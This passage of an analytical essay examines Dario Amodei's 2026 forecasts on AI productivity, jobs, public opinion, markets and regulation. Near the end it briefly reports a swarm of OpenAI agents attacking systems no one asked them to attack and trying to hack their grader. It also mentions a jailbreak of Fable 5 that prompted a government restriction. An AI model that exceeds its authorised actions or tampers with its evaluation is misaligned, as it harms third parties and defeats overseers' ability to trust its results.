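Here p is the share of the original time spent on the steps that become faster, s is how many times faster they become, and S is the speed-up of the whole process.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI takes over steps that used to fill 95 of them. If it does those steps instantly, the project takes five hours and goes 20 times faster, the figure Amodei gave Kamath. If AI is only ten times as fast as a person, the project takes 14.5 hours and goes 6.9 times faster. If AI is 100 times as fast, the project goes 16.8 times faster. However fast the model gets, the project can't go more than 20 times faster unless AI also takes over some of the five remaining human hours.

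The human part of the work can also grow. If AI produces so much output that checking it takes ten hours instead of five, the maximum gain falls from 20-fold to 10-fold.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. But the number of finished pieces of work that reached users barely changed, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes.

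Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. By the time developers had autonomous agents, AI had increased their saved changes to code by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, where zero would mean that extra AI work is useless without matching human work.

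An elasticity of 0.25 severely limits how much additional AI effort can raise output. In a standard production formula that gives AI and human effort equal weight, multiplying AI effort by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and multiplying it without limit raises output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30% that Demirer and colleagues measured for releases.

These limits may not last. Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve the human bottlenecks. AI companies may already be further along in overcoming them. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic can also reorganise its own work around its models without waiting for a customer's legal review.

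### Radiologists

Amodei told Kamath that radiologists had kept their jobs because they now walk patients through their scans. He was right that demand for radiologists had held up. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American residency programmes in diagnostic radiology had offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4% more than in 2024.

His explanation is less accurate, since radiologists had not stopped reading scans. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and much of the rest dealing with other doctors, teaching and supervising scans. If AI did all the interpretation instantly, a radiologist could handle at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as many cases, according to Amdahl's law. If doctors then ordered 56% more scans because results came back sooner, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before.

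The example shows how a job can survive when AI masters its central skill. It is less reassuring for occupations where workers spend most of the day using that skill, or where customers wouldn't buy much more of the service at a lower price.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the most developed case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control and expect it to transform the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

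Their argument separates four stages that benchmark-based forecasts tend to merge. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations then change how they work to make good use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages in order with language models, AI code editors, individuals making simple apps, and extremely personalised software. He also argues that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

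Some evidence from manufacturing supports this view. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on data from 2017 and 2021, and found that industrial AI followed a "J-curve", in which productivity and profits fell at first and gains came later. Older businesses suffered most of the losses. The study did not look at language models, and a factory is harder to reorganize than a software team, but the pattern would explain why a useful technology might look disappointing for several years.

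The theory doesn't depend on models being weak, so the proofs of autumn 2026 don't refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (September 2025) objected to readers adopting their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5. They asked how good people's evidence could be if one product release changed their minds about AI's whole trajectory. They also said they were expanding the argument into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027.

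Even some critics accept their timing. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens rejects the word "normal" because AI may change what it means to be human, but thinks they are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

Amodei's strongest evidence against slow change is that Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year, faster than electricity companies ever grew. But Patel puts the world's wage bill at more than $50 trillion a year, and Anthropic's annual revenue rate of $65 billion in September was only about 0.13% of that. Two more years of tenfold growth would raise the share to 13%, and the growth would have to come increasingly from the food-sales companies that Amodei describes as slow.

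Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on comparisons with earlier technologies that couldn't help people install them, such as the electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory. A model can rewrite a company's old software and train its staff, which is a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. People would still need to approve the changes, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. The longer code reviews that Chen and Stratton found are an early example.

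### Patel's objection

Patel, by contrast, told Amodei that diffusion was "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. Hiring a person is slow and risky, yet companies do it all the time because people are useful. Patel argues that a model should be easier to hire, since it can read a company's messages and files in minutes, its copies can share what they learn, and an employer who has tested one copy can hire more of the same. If companies still prefer people, he concludes, the models must lack something.

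Amodei insisted that diffusion was real and not only a matter of the models' limitations. Patel cited against him a trial of experienced programmers that METR had run the year before.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes that trial. It involved 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

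The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and had strict standards for new code. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising their results to other settings or later models. Earlier experiments had found gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers in which access to AI increased completed tasks by 26%, and by more for less experienced people. But Becker and colleagues point out that developers can produce more code or submissions without getting more done, by writing longer code or splitting work into smaller pieces.

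Managers can make the same mistake. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double engineers' productivity within a year and measured productivity by the number of code submissions each engineer completed.

METR's next experiment, which began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now cut the time tasks took by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. Becker and colleagues considered the results unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One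 avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Withholding a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to two hours. AI halves the total, from 36 hours to 18. If the developer keeps the long task out of the experiment, the measured effect is zero.

People's own estimates are much higher, but people tend to overstate the gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the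 dashboard may matter little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the mistaken impressions in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed tenfold gains in value. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

The models have kept improving since then. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the improvement from one model to the other, not the total benefit of using AI. The task also had a clear score, which favours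 AI.

Patel's strongest evidence comes from app marketplaces. A lone developer can publish an app without going through a procurement department, so if bureaucracy were the only obstacle, these marketplaces should be full of popular new apps. Demirer and colleagues studied four large marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. This is partly because people have only so many hours to spend on apps. But together with Hong's finding that the best models still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own staff, the result suggests that Patel was partly right. Companies were slow to use what models could already do, but models also couldn't do enough of the job by themselves. Some of the delay will therefore last until models improve, even if companies finish their legal reviews sooner.

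### Why Anthropic didn't buy more compute

Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could get, if a "country of geniuses" was one to three years away and its work would be worth trillions of dollars.

Amodei answered with the example of Anthropic, which had to reserve data centres one or two years ahead. Its revenue was about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To prepare, Anthropic would have to commit to about $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. But if revenue then reached only $800 billion, 80 times its level two years earlier, he said nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The same would happen if growth came a year late or was fivefold instead of tenfold.

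He added that the industry as a whole was building roughly as much capacity as Patel's reasoning implied. He estimated that companies would build 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this would triple every year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. According to Evans (2026), the four biggest platform companies had announced $650 billion of spending by February. So the industry as a whole can bet on rapid progress while each company limits its own risk.

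Patel objected that he would happily pay $5 trillion to run an actual country of human geniuses. If established companies were slow to hire them, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei replied that returns diminish, and asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. This is a good argument about training, where each further gain takes several times as much compute, but a weaker one about running the finished model, because three times the compute runs three times as many geniuses. His answer makes sense only if he expects even geniuses to spend a long time waiting for customers, clinical trials and regulators.

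The purchases are consistent with the probabilities he gave Patel. A 50% chance of arrival within two or three years implies a chance of roughly 37–50% by the end of 2027. A company that staked its survival on that date would be more likely to fail than not, even if customers adopted the technology quickly. Amodei could therefore buy cautiously and still believe his forecast. His caution shows that he took the possibility of delay seriously enough to plan a business around it, though his tsunami comparison doesn't convey that doubt.

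Anthropic's revenue kept pace with the tenfold curve through September. Tunguz, in *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying in the second quarter that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet all its demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. Buying more capacity in February would have paid off so far, but that doesn't mean it was a good bet at the time.

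### Jobs

Amodei's forecast of heavy losses in entry-level office work has more than three years left. The studies published in 2026 found no general collapse in employment but did find signs of trouble for young people.

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at companies that adopted coding agents. Their data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but the estimate for engineers is much less precise and can't rule out a fall as large as 13.8%.

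Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), economists at Stanford, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than that of their peers. Even so, the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The 19% is a difference between groups, not a count of jobs that have disappeared. If employment among the peers had grown by 10%, for instance, employment in the exposed group would have shrunk by about 11%.

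*Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This is what one would expect if employers hire fewer beginners before they dismiss anyone, since leaving a junior post empty avoids redundancy payments and union disputes.

But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November report by the news site Head Topics. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a weaker labour market for young people generally. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when central banks were raising interest rates sharply, so either AI or higher rates could have caused a fall in hiring that began around then.

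Code reviews might help separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates. If AI is replacing beginners, companies that adopt agents should hire fewer junior programmers than similar companies that don't, even at the same interest rates. If review remains the bottleneck, those companies should also want more senior programmers who can do it. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites measurements from 22,000 developers in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents all grew several times faster than individual output.

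## What the public, investors and governments recognised

Amodei told Kamath that society did not recognise what was coming. This was only his impression, but surveys, share prices and laws provide some evidence of how much society recognised. "Recognition" could mean having heard of human-level AI, believing that it is near, worrying about it or preparing for it. People can do one of these without the others. A fund manager, for instance, can invest heavily in data centres without worrying about AI.

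### What people had heard and feared by February 2026

Nearly everyone in the United States had heard of AI when Amodei spoke. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults and found that about 95% had heard or read at least a little about it. Half said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Another 10% were more excited than concerned, and most of the others felt both equally.

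Awareness was lower in many other countries. In Pew's 2025 survey of about 28,000 people in 25 countries, roughly a third of adults in the median country had heard a lot about AI. In India, where Amodei gave the interview, the figure was about one in seven.

Many Americans were already worried that AI would eliminate jobs. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. People were calmer about their own prospects. In an October 2024 Pew survey of workers, about a third expected AI to mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. These answers are consistent, since AI could eliminate many jobs and still spare most workers. But they suggest that many people thought AI job losses would happen to others, which may be part of what Amodei had noticed.

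His second complaint, that the public was not aware of the risks, was largely wrong about the United States. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank. It asked whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, or to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 adults and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never develop it.

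Amodei has a better case if he meant catastrophic risks in particular. In mid-2025 the polling company YouGov found that a large minority of Americans, about 43%, were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

### When people expect human-level AI

None of those questions measures whether people thought human-level AI was near, because someone who expects it in 2090 can be just as worried as someone who expects it next year. Surveys that ask for a date are much rarer.

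The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies attitudes to digital minds, asked American adults in its AIMS survey to guess how many years away different types of AI were. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that the median guess in 2023 was two years for AGI (2025) and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence (2028). Taken literally, the typical American who gave a date was more confident of rapid progress than Amodei was.

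There are good reasons not to take it literally. The medians exclude everyone who said the technology would never arrive. If a quarter of people had said "never", the median for the whole sample would be the date by which two thirds of the others expected it, which could be much later. The dates are also hard to reconcile. Most definitions make AGI at least roughly equivalent to human-level AI, yet people put them three years apart, and they expected superintelligence no later than human-level AI. Many respondents were probably reacting to unfamiliar labels. The wording "If you had to guess" also draws answers from people who have never thought about the matter.

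Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had asked 2,000 Americans a clearer question in June 2018, in a survey published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They asked how likely it was that, by 2028, machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. The median answer was 54%. That is close to what Amodei told Patel in 2026, although he had a more demanding standard in mind. However, people gave this answer before GPT-2 existed, so they can't have based it on the progress that persuaded him. Someone with no idea may also say "about 50%" because it is in the middle.

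The public looks more conservative on concrete questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its LEAP panel in 2025, members of the public expected slower AI progress than the experts did. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 and spring 2026 on a scale of social impact, where credit cards are a level 7 and the rise of humans is a level 10. Both groups had raised their expectations for 2040.

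So the surveys support a weaker version of Amodei's claim. Many Americans would say, if asked, that human-level AI was a few years away, but few seem to have believed it firmly enough to affect their other expectations. A survey could test this by describing a specific ability, such as doing the respondent's own job for a year without supervision, and asking when they expect AI to have it and what they have changed as a result.

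A warning much like Amodei's was also reaching a large audience at the time. About two weeks before Kamath released the interview, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, published an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". He compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had heard of a virus in China but had no idea that it was about to change their lives. The essay was one of the most widely circulated pieces of writing on the internet that month. X counted tens of millions of views, but it counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people will have read all several thousand words.

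### Opinion in the autumn

By September 2026, most American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned. The total of 73% is far above the 43% YouGov found a year earlier. Some of the difference must come from the wording, because it is easier to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race.

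A Politico poll that month supports the same conclusion. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took it to show that most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk of this.

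Most people also wanted development to slow down. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In October, 64% told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) likewise found that Americans preferred slowing AI down to stopping it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances but feared for jobs.

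Support for safety rules had changed much less. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, compared with the 80% who had chosen rules over speed in Gallup's poll 16 months earlier. Fifty-three per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, despite the summer's events. People seem to have become more afraid of the worst outcomes without changing their other views of AI much.

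The public's fears also differed from those behind Amodei's proposals that month. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents. Amodei worries about both, but he was calling for a slowdown largely because of the agents.

In the same poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% trusted them a lot. This makes it hard to tell which of those leaders' warnings people had accepted. A person may believe that AI is dangerous, partly because the people building it seem untrustworthy, but dismiss their forecasts of human-level AI as advertising. These polls measure worry well, but they do little to confirm or refute Amodei's first complaint in February, that people don't recognise how close the models are to human-level AI.

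### Software shares and Anthropic's valuation

Investors have more reason than survey respondents to think carefully, because a bad forecast costs them money. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks on a user's computer. At the start of February, after the company had added tools for legal and other specialist work, shares in software and data companies fell sharply. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, lost about 16% in a day, and India's main index of IT companies fell about 6% the next day. Landymore puts the total loss at hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors had just marked down Bangalore's best-known industry because of Anthropic's product when Amodei visited the city and said that people were not paying attention.

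The fall shows that investors took AI seriously, but not that they expected human-level AI. A simple formula for the price of a share is

P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's dividend, r is the return investors require and g is the rate at which they expect dividends to grow. If r is 9% and g is 5%, the share is worth 25 times its dividend. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4%, it is worth 20 times, a fall of 20%. A fall of this size therefore requires only a slightly worse outlook for software, and cheap AI competitors could cause that without matching human intelligence. Investors who expected AI to replace most office workers within a few years would also have had to reconsider the banks that lend to those workers and the landlords who rent out their offices.

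Anthropic's valuation is a more direct measure of optimism. In February investors valued the company at $380 billion, which was 38 times its annual revenue rate at the start of the year, or 27 times the higher rate it had reached by February. By late September, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). With revenue at about $65 billion a year, that would be about 31 times revenue. The hoped-for value was more than five times the February valuation, but it had risen roughly in line with sales. Investors could therefore accept it without having changed their minds about what AI would eventually do.

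It is also small compared with the world's wage bill, since $2 trillion would cover only roughly two weeks of wages. A company certain to own a country of geniuses from 2027 should be worth far more, though it is quite possible that competition would force it to sell their work very cheaply. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so investors who read it had at least been told about the danger.

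The largest platforms' spending on data centres was also a kind of preparation, but it was for building AI, and little of it would help society cope with the consequences.

### What interest rates imply

Share prices are hard to interpret because AI helps some companies and ruins others. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a clearer test in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, which grew out of an essay they published in January 2023. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and those who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save either. If people expect transformative AI, whether good or bad, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should therefore rise.

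The standard formula is

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The term ρ measures impatience, including the chance of not living to spend the money. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and g is 2%, the real rate is 3%.

When growth is uncertain, one has to average over the possible futures. Suppose investors think there is some chance that growth will jump to 30% a year, a common threshold for "transformative" AI, after three more ordinary years. With the same ρ and γ, the real interest rate on a ten-year bond is

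r = ρ − (1/10) · ln[p · e^(−2.16) + (1 − p) · e^(−0.2)]

where p is the probability of the jump. The exponents 2.16 and 0.2 are the total growth over ten years with and without it. A 10% chance raises the rate from 3% to 3.9%, and a 50% chance raises it to 8.6%. In February 2026, ten-year American government bonds that protect against inflation yielded a little under 2%. This was high by the standards of the 2010s but nowhere near what investors would demand if they shared Amodei's hunch and expected it to transform growth. On the other hand, a rise of less than one point would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary effects of government borrowing, so bond prices can't rule out that investors took the prospect somewhat seriously.

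One objection to the formula is that it assumes everyone will share in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs should save more, which pushes rates down, and if most of the gains go to a few owners of AI companies, ordinary bondholders may not expect to be richer at all. A rise in rates would not be clear evidence that investors expect human-level AI either, because building data centres requires heavy borrowing whether or not the models ever reach that level.

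*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, found that long-term bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple economic model of the kind described above, this means that investors lowered either their growth forecasts or the probability they gave to extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an end to scarcity. This is an odd reaction to better AI, and with only a modest number of releases, other news could account for some of it. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that bond investors were steadily coming to expect the powerful AI that Amodei predicts.

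Bond prices are better evidence of what investors believed than of whether they were right. US shares reached a record high on 19 February 2020, after weeks of reports about the coronavirus, and then lost a third of their value in about a month. Amodei could fairly say that in February 2026 investors had heard about powerful AI and invested heavily in it, but still had not priced in its arrival.

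### The law when Amodei spoke

Governments had done more by February 2026 than Amodei's complaint suggests. SB 53, the California law he praised to Kamath, had been in force since 1 January. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than Anthropic's hourly revenue at the start of the year.

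New York's governor had signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, but it was not due to take effect until 2027.

The European Union's AI Act was the most ambitious of these laws. From August 2025, developers of general-purpose models had to provide the EU with documentation, and those who used more than 10^25 operations to train a model also had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission was due to gain enforcement powers a year later, including the power to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and to have a model withdrawn from the market. When Amodei said that governments hadn't acted, the Act was already law, but nobody could yet enforce its rules on models like his.

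The American federal government was moving in the other direction. In December 2025 Trump had signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But his administration evidently considered AI important. Landymore reports that in the week of the interview the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to relax its restrictions on military use of its models or lose a $200 million contract.

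Some officials may also have expected faster progress than their governments' laws would suggest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of those surveyed expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years, with superintelligence soon after. More than half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they considered acceptable. The group is small, and people who answer a survey about AI probably think about it more than their colleagues do. But if their views are at all typical of security officials, lack of recognition can't fully explain weak laws.

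### The June restrictions

In the most forceful American action, the Commerce Department used its existing powers on 12 June 2026 to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

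Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a way to get round the model's safeguards. The company replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the ability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By November it was selling a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public.

The order proves that a government could take a leading model off the market almost immediately, without waiting years for Congress. It is weaker evidence that officials had accepted Amodei's forecast, because a government can treat a model as a dangerous export for what it does today, as it would a missile part, without having a view on human-level AI. The form of the order also suited a safety problem poorly, since an American can exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can.

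The order came a day after Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed a more systematic approach. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it. He also wanted explicit protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On the day of the order, his company objected to the government's judgement about its model.

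He also described a recent executive order by Trump as an incremental move towards a greater role for government. He said Illinois's SB 315 was the third state law that Anthropic had helped to pass, after laws in California and New York. All three are mainly about transparency, which he thought was no longer enough.

### An accord, a bill and two foreign warnings

On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, each company should monitor its models' dangerous abilities, have a dedicated team run the controls, bring in an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the work. Several of the companies already did some of this.

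Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as companies accepting responsibility, according to Basu. Trump did sign one binding document that day, an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

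In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It was the strictest measure any member of Congress had yet proposed in this debate, and it has not become law.

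Foreign governments became more outspoken in November. On the 30th Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI law in September, but Burnham indicated that it should wait until countries had agreed on principles.

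China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Like Burnham's speech, the essay has no legal force. The announcement commits China to a direction, but companies have nothing to comply with until the laws are in place.

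Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as agreed during a state visit in September. Although a hotline is useful only after something has gone wrong, setting one up suggests that both governments saw AI as more than a minor technology.

By late 2026, leaders in Washington, London and Beijing were talking publicly about superintelligence, something Amodei could not have said of them in February. Binding rules had changed much less. In his November essay, Amodei was still proposing principles for a future American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a wider limit on the pace of development.

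### From "wake up" to "slow down"

Amodei's view of other people's awareness changed quickly during the year. In January he wrote that "Humanity needs to wake up", and Axios described him as deeply worried that governments, companies and the public were vastly underestimating the dangers. He told Kamath much the same in February. In June Amodei called the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable" and found many policymakers more open to action, though he worried that their early measures were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

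In his account, the main change was in what people could see. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security weaknesses had alarmed banks and governments. Before that, he wrote, anyone who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something comparable to the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency. He added that even willing governments would have found it difficult to design the right policies, because nobody knew what form the risks would take.

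This explanation is more generous than the one he gave Kamath. In February he said people were explaining away a tsunami they could see, but in June he allowed that for years AI progress had looked unremarkable to anyone who wasn't extrapolating. The June explanation is also another reason to doubt that governments failed to act because the public was unaware. If no one knew which rules to write, more public awareness would have helped only to a limited extent.

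Amodei also thought public hostility to data centres was largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. If he is right, some of the people who seemed to be ignoring the tsunami were expressing their worry about it by opposing data centres. His June proposals for the economy included better statistics on job losses, insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work and, if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, long-term income support.

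By September Amodei was alarmed by the speed of AI progress itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

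His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others could verify its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wanted to give companies enough time to make each model safe, not to halt training altogether.

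Other insiders also spoke out. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry a few days earlier, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the American government for regulation.

Amodei still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute first called for one, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone much or to act coherently on their own. Studying them for safety would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. By his standards, then, people who ignored the early calls for a pause were right to do so, and the failure of recognition he complained about in February must have been fairly recent.

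In interviews around the same time, he gave two more reasons to judge the public less harshly. Judging by the title of the clip that accompanied CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign…"* (2026), the speed of progress had surprised even him, though he had spent a decade extrapolating the curves and had access to unreleased models. In the headline of his *Sunday Morning* interview, CBS News also quotes him as saying of AI's risks, "For too long the industry lied". If the companies that knew most had misled people about the dangers, the industry was partly to blame for the public's failure to see them.

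## Whether disagreement counts as denial

People whom an industry has misled are not in denial, because they have reasoned from bad information and better information should change their minds. Amodei's remark that people are "coming up with explanations" suggests that they have seen good evidence and are explaining it away, which is less innocent. Some people surely do this, but others doubt him for good reasons, and still others believe him and do nothing. A pollster, or a chief executive trying to get people's attention, could easily mistake one group for another.

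### Literal, interpretive and implicatory denial

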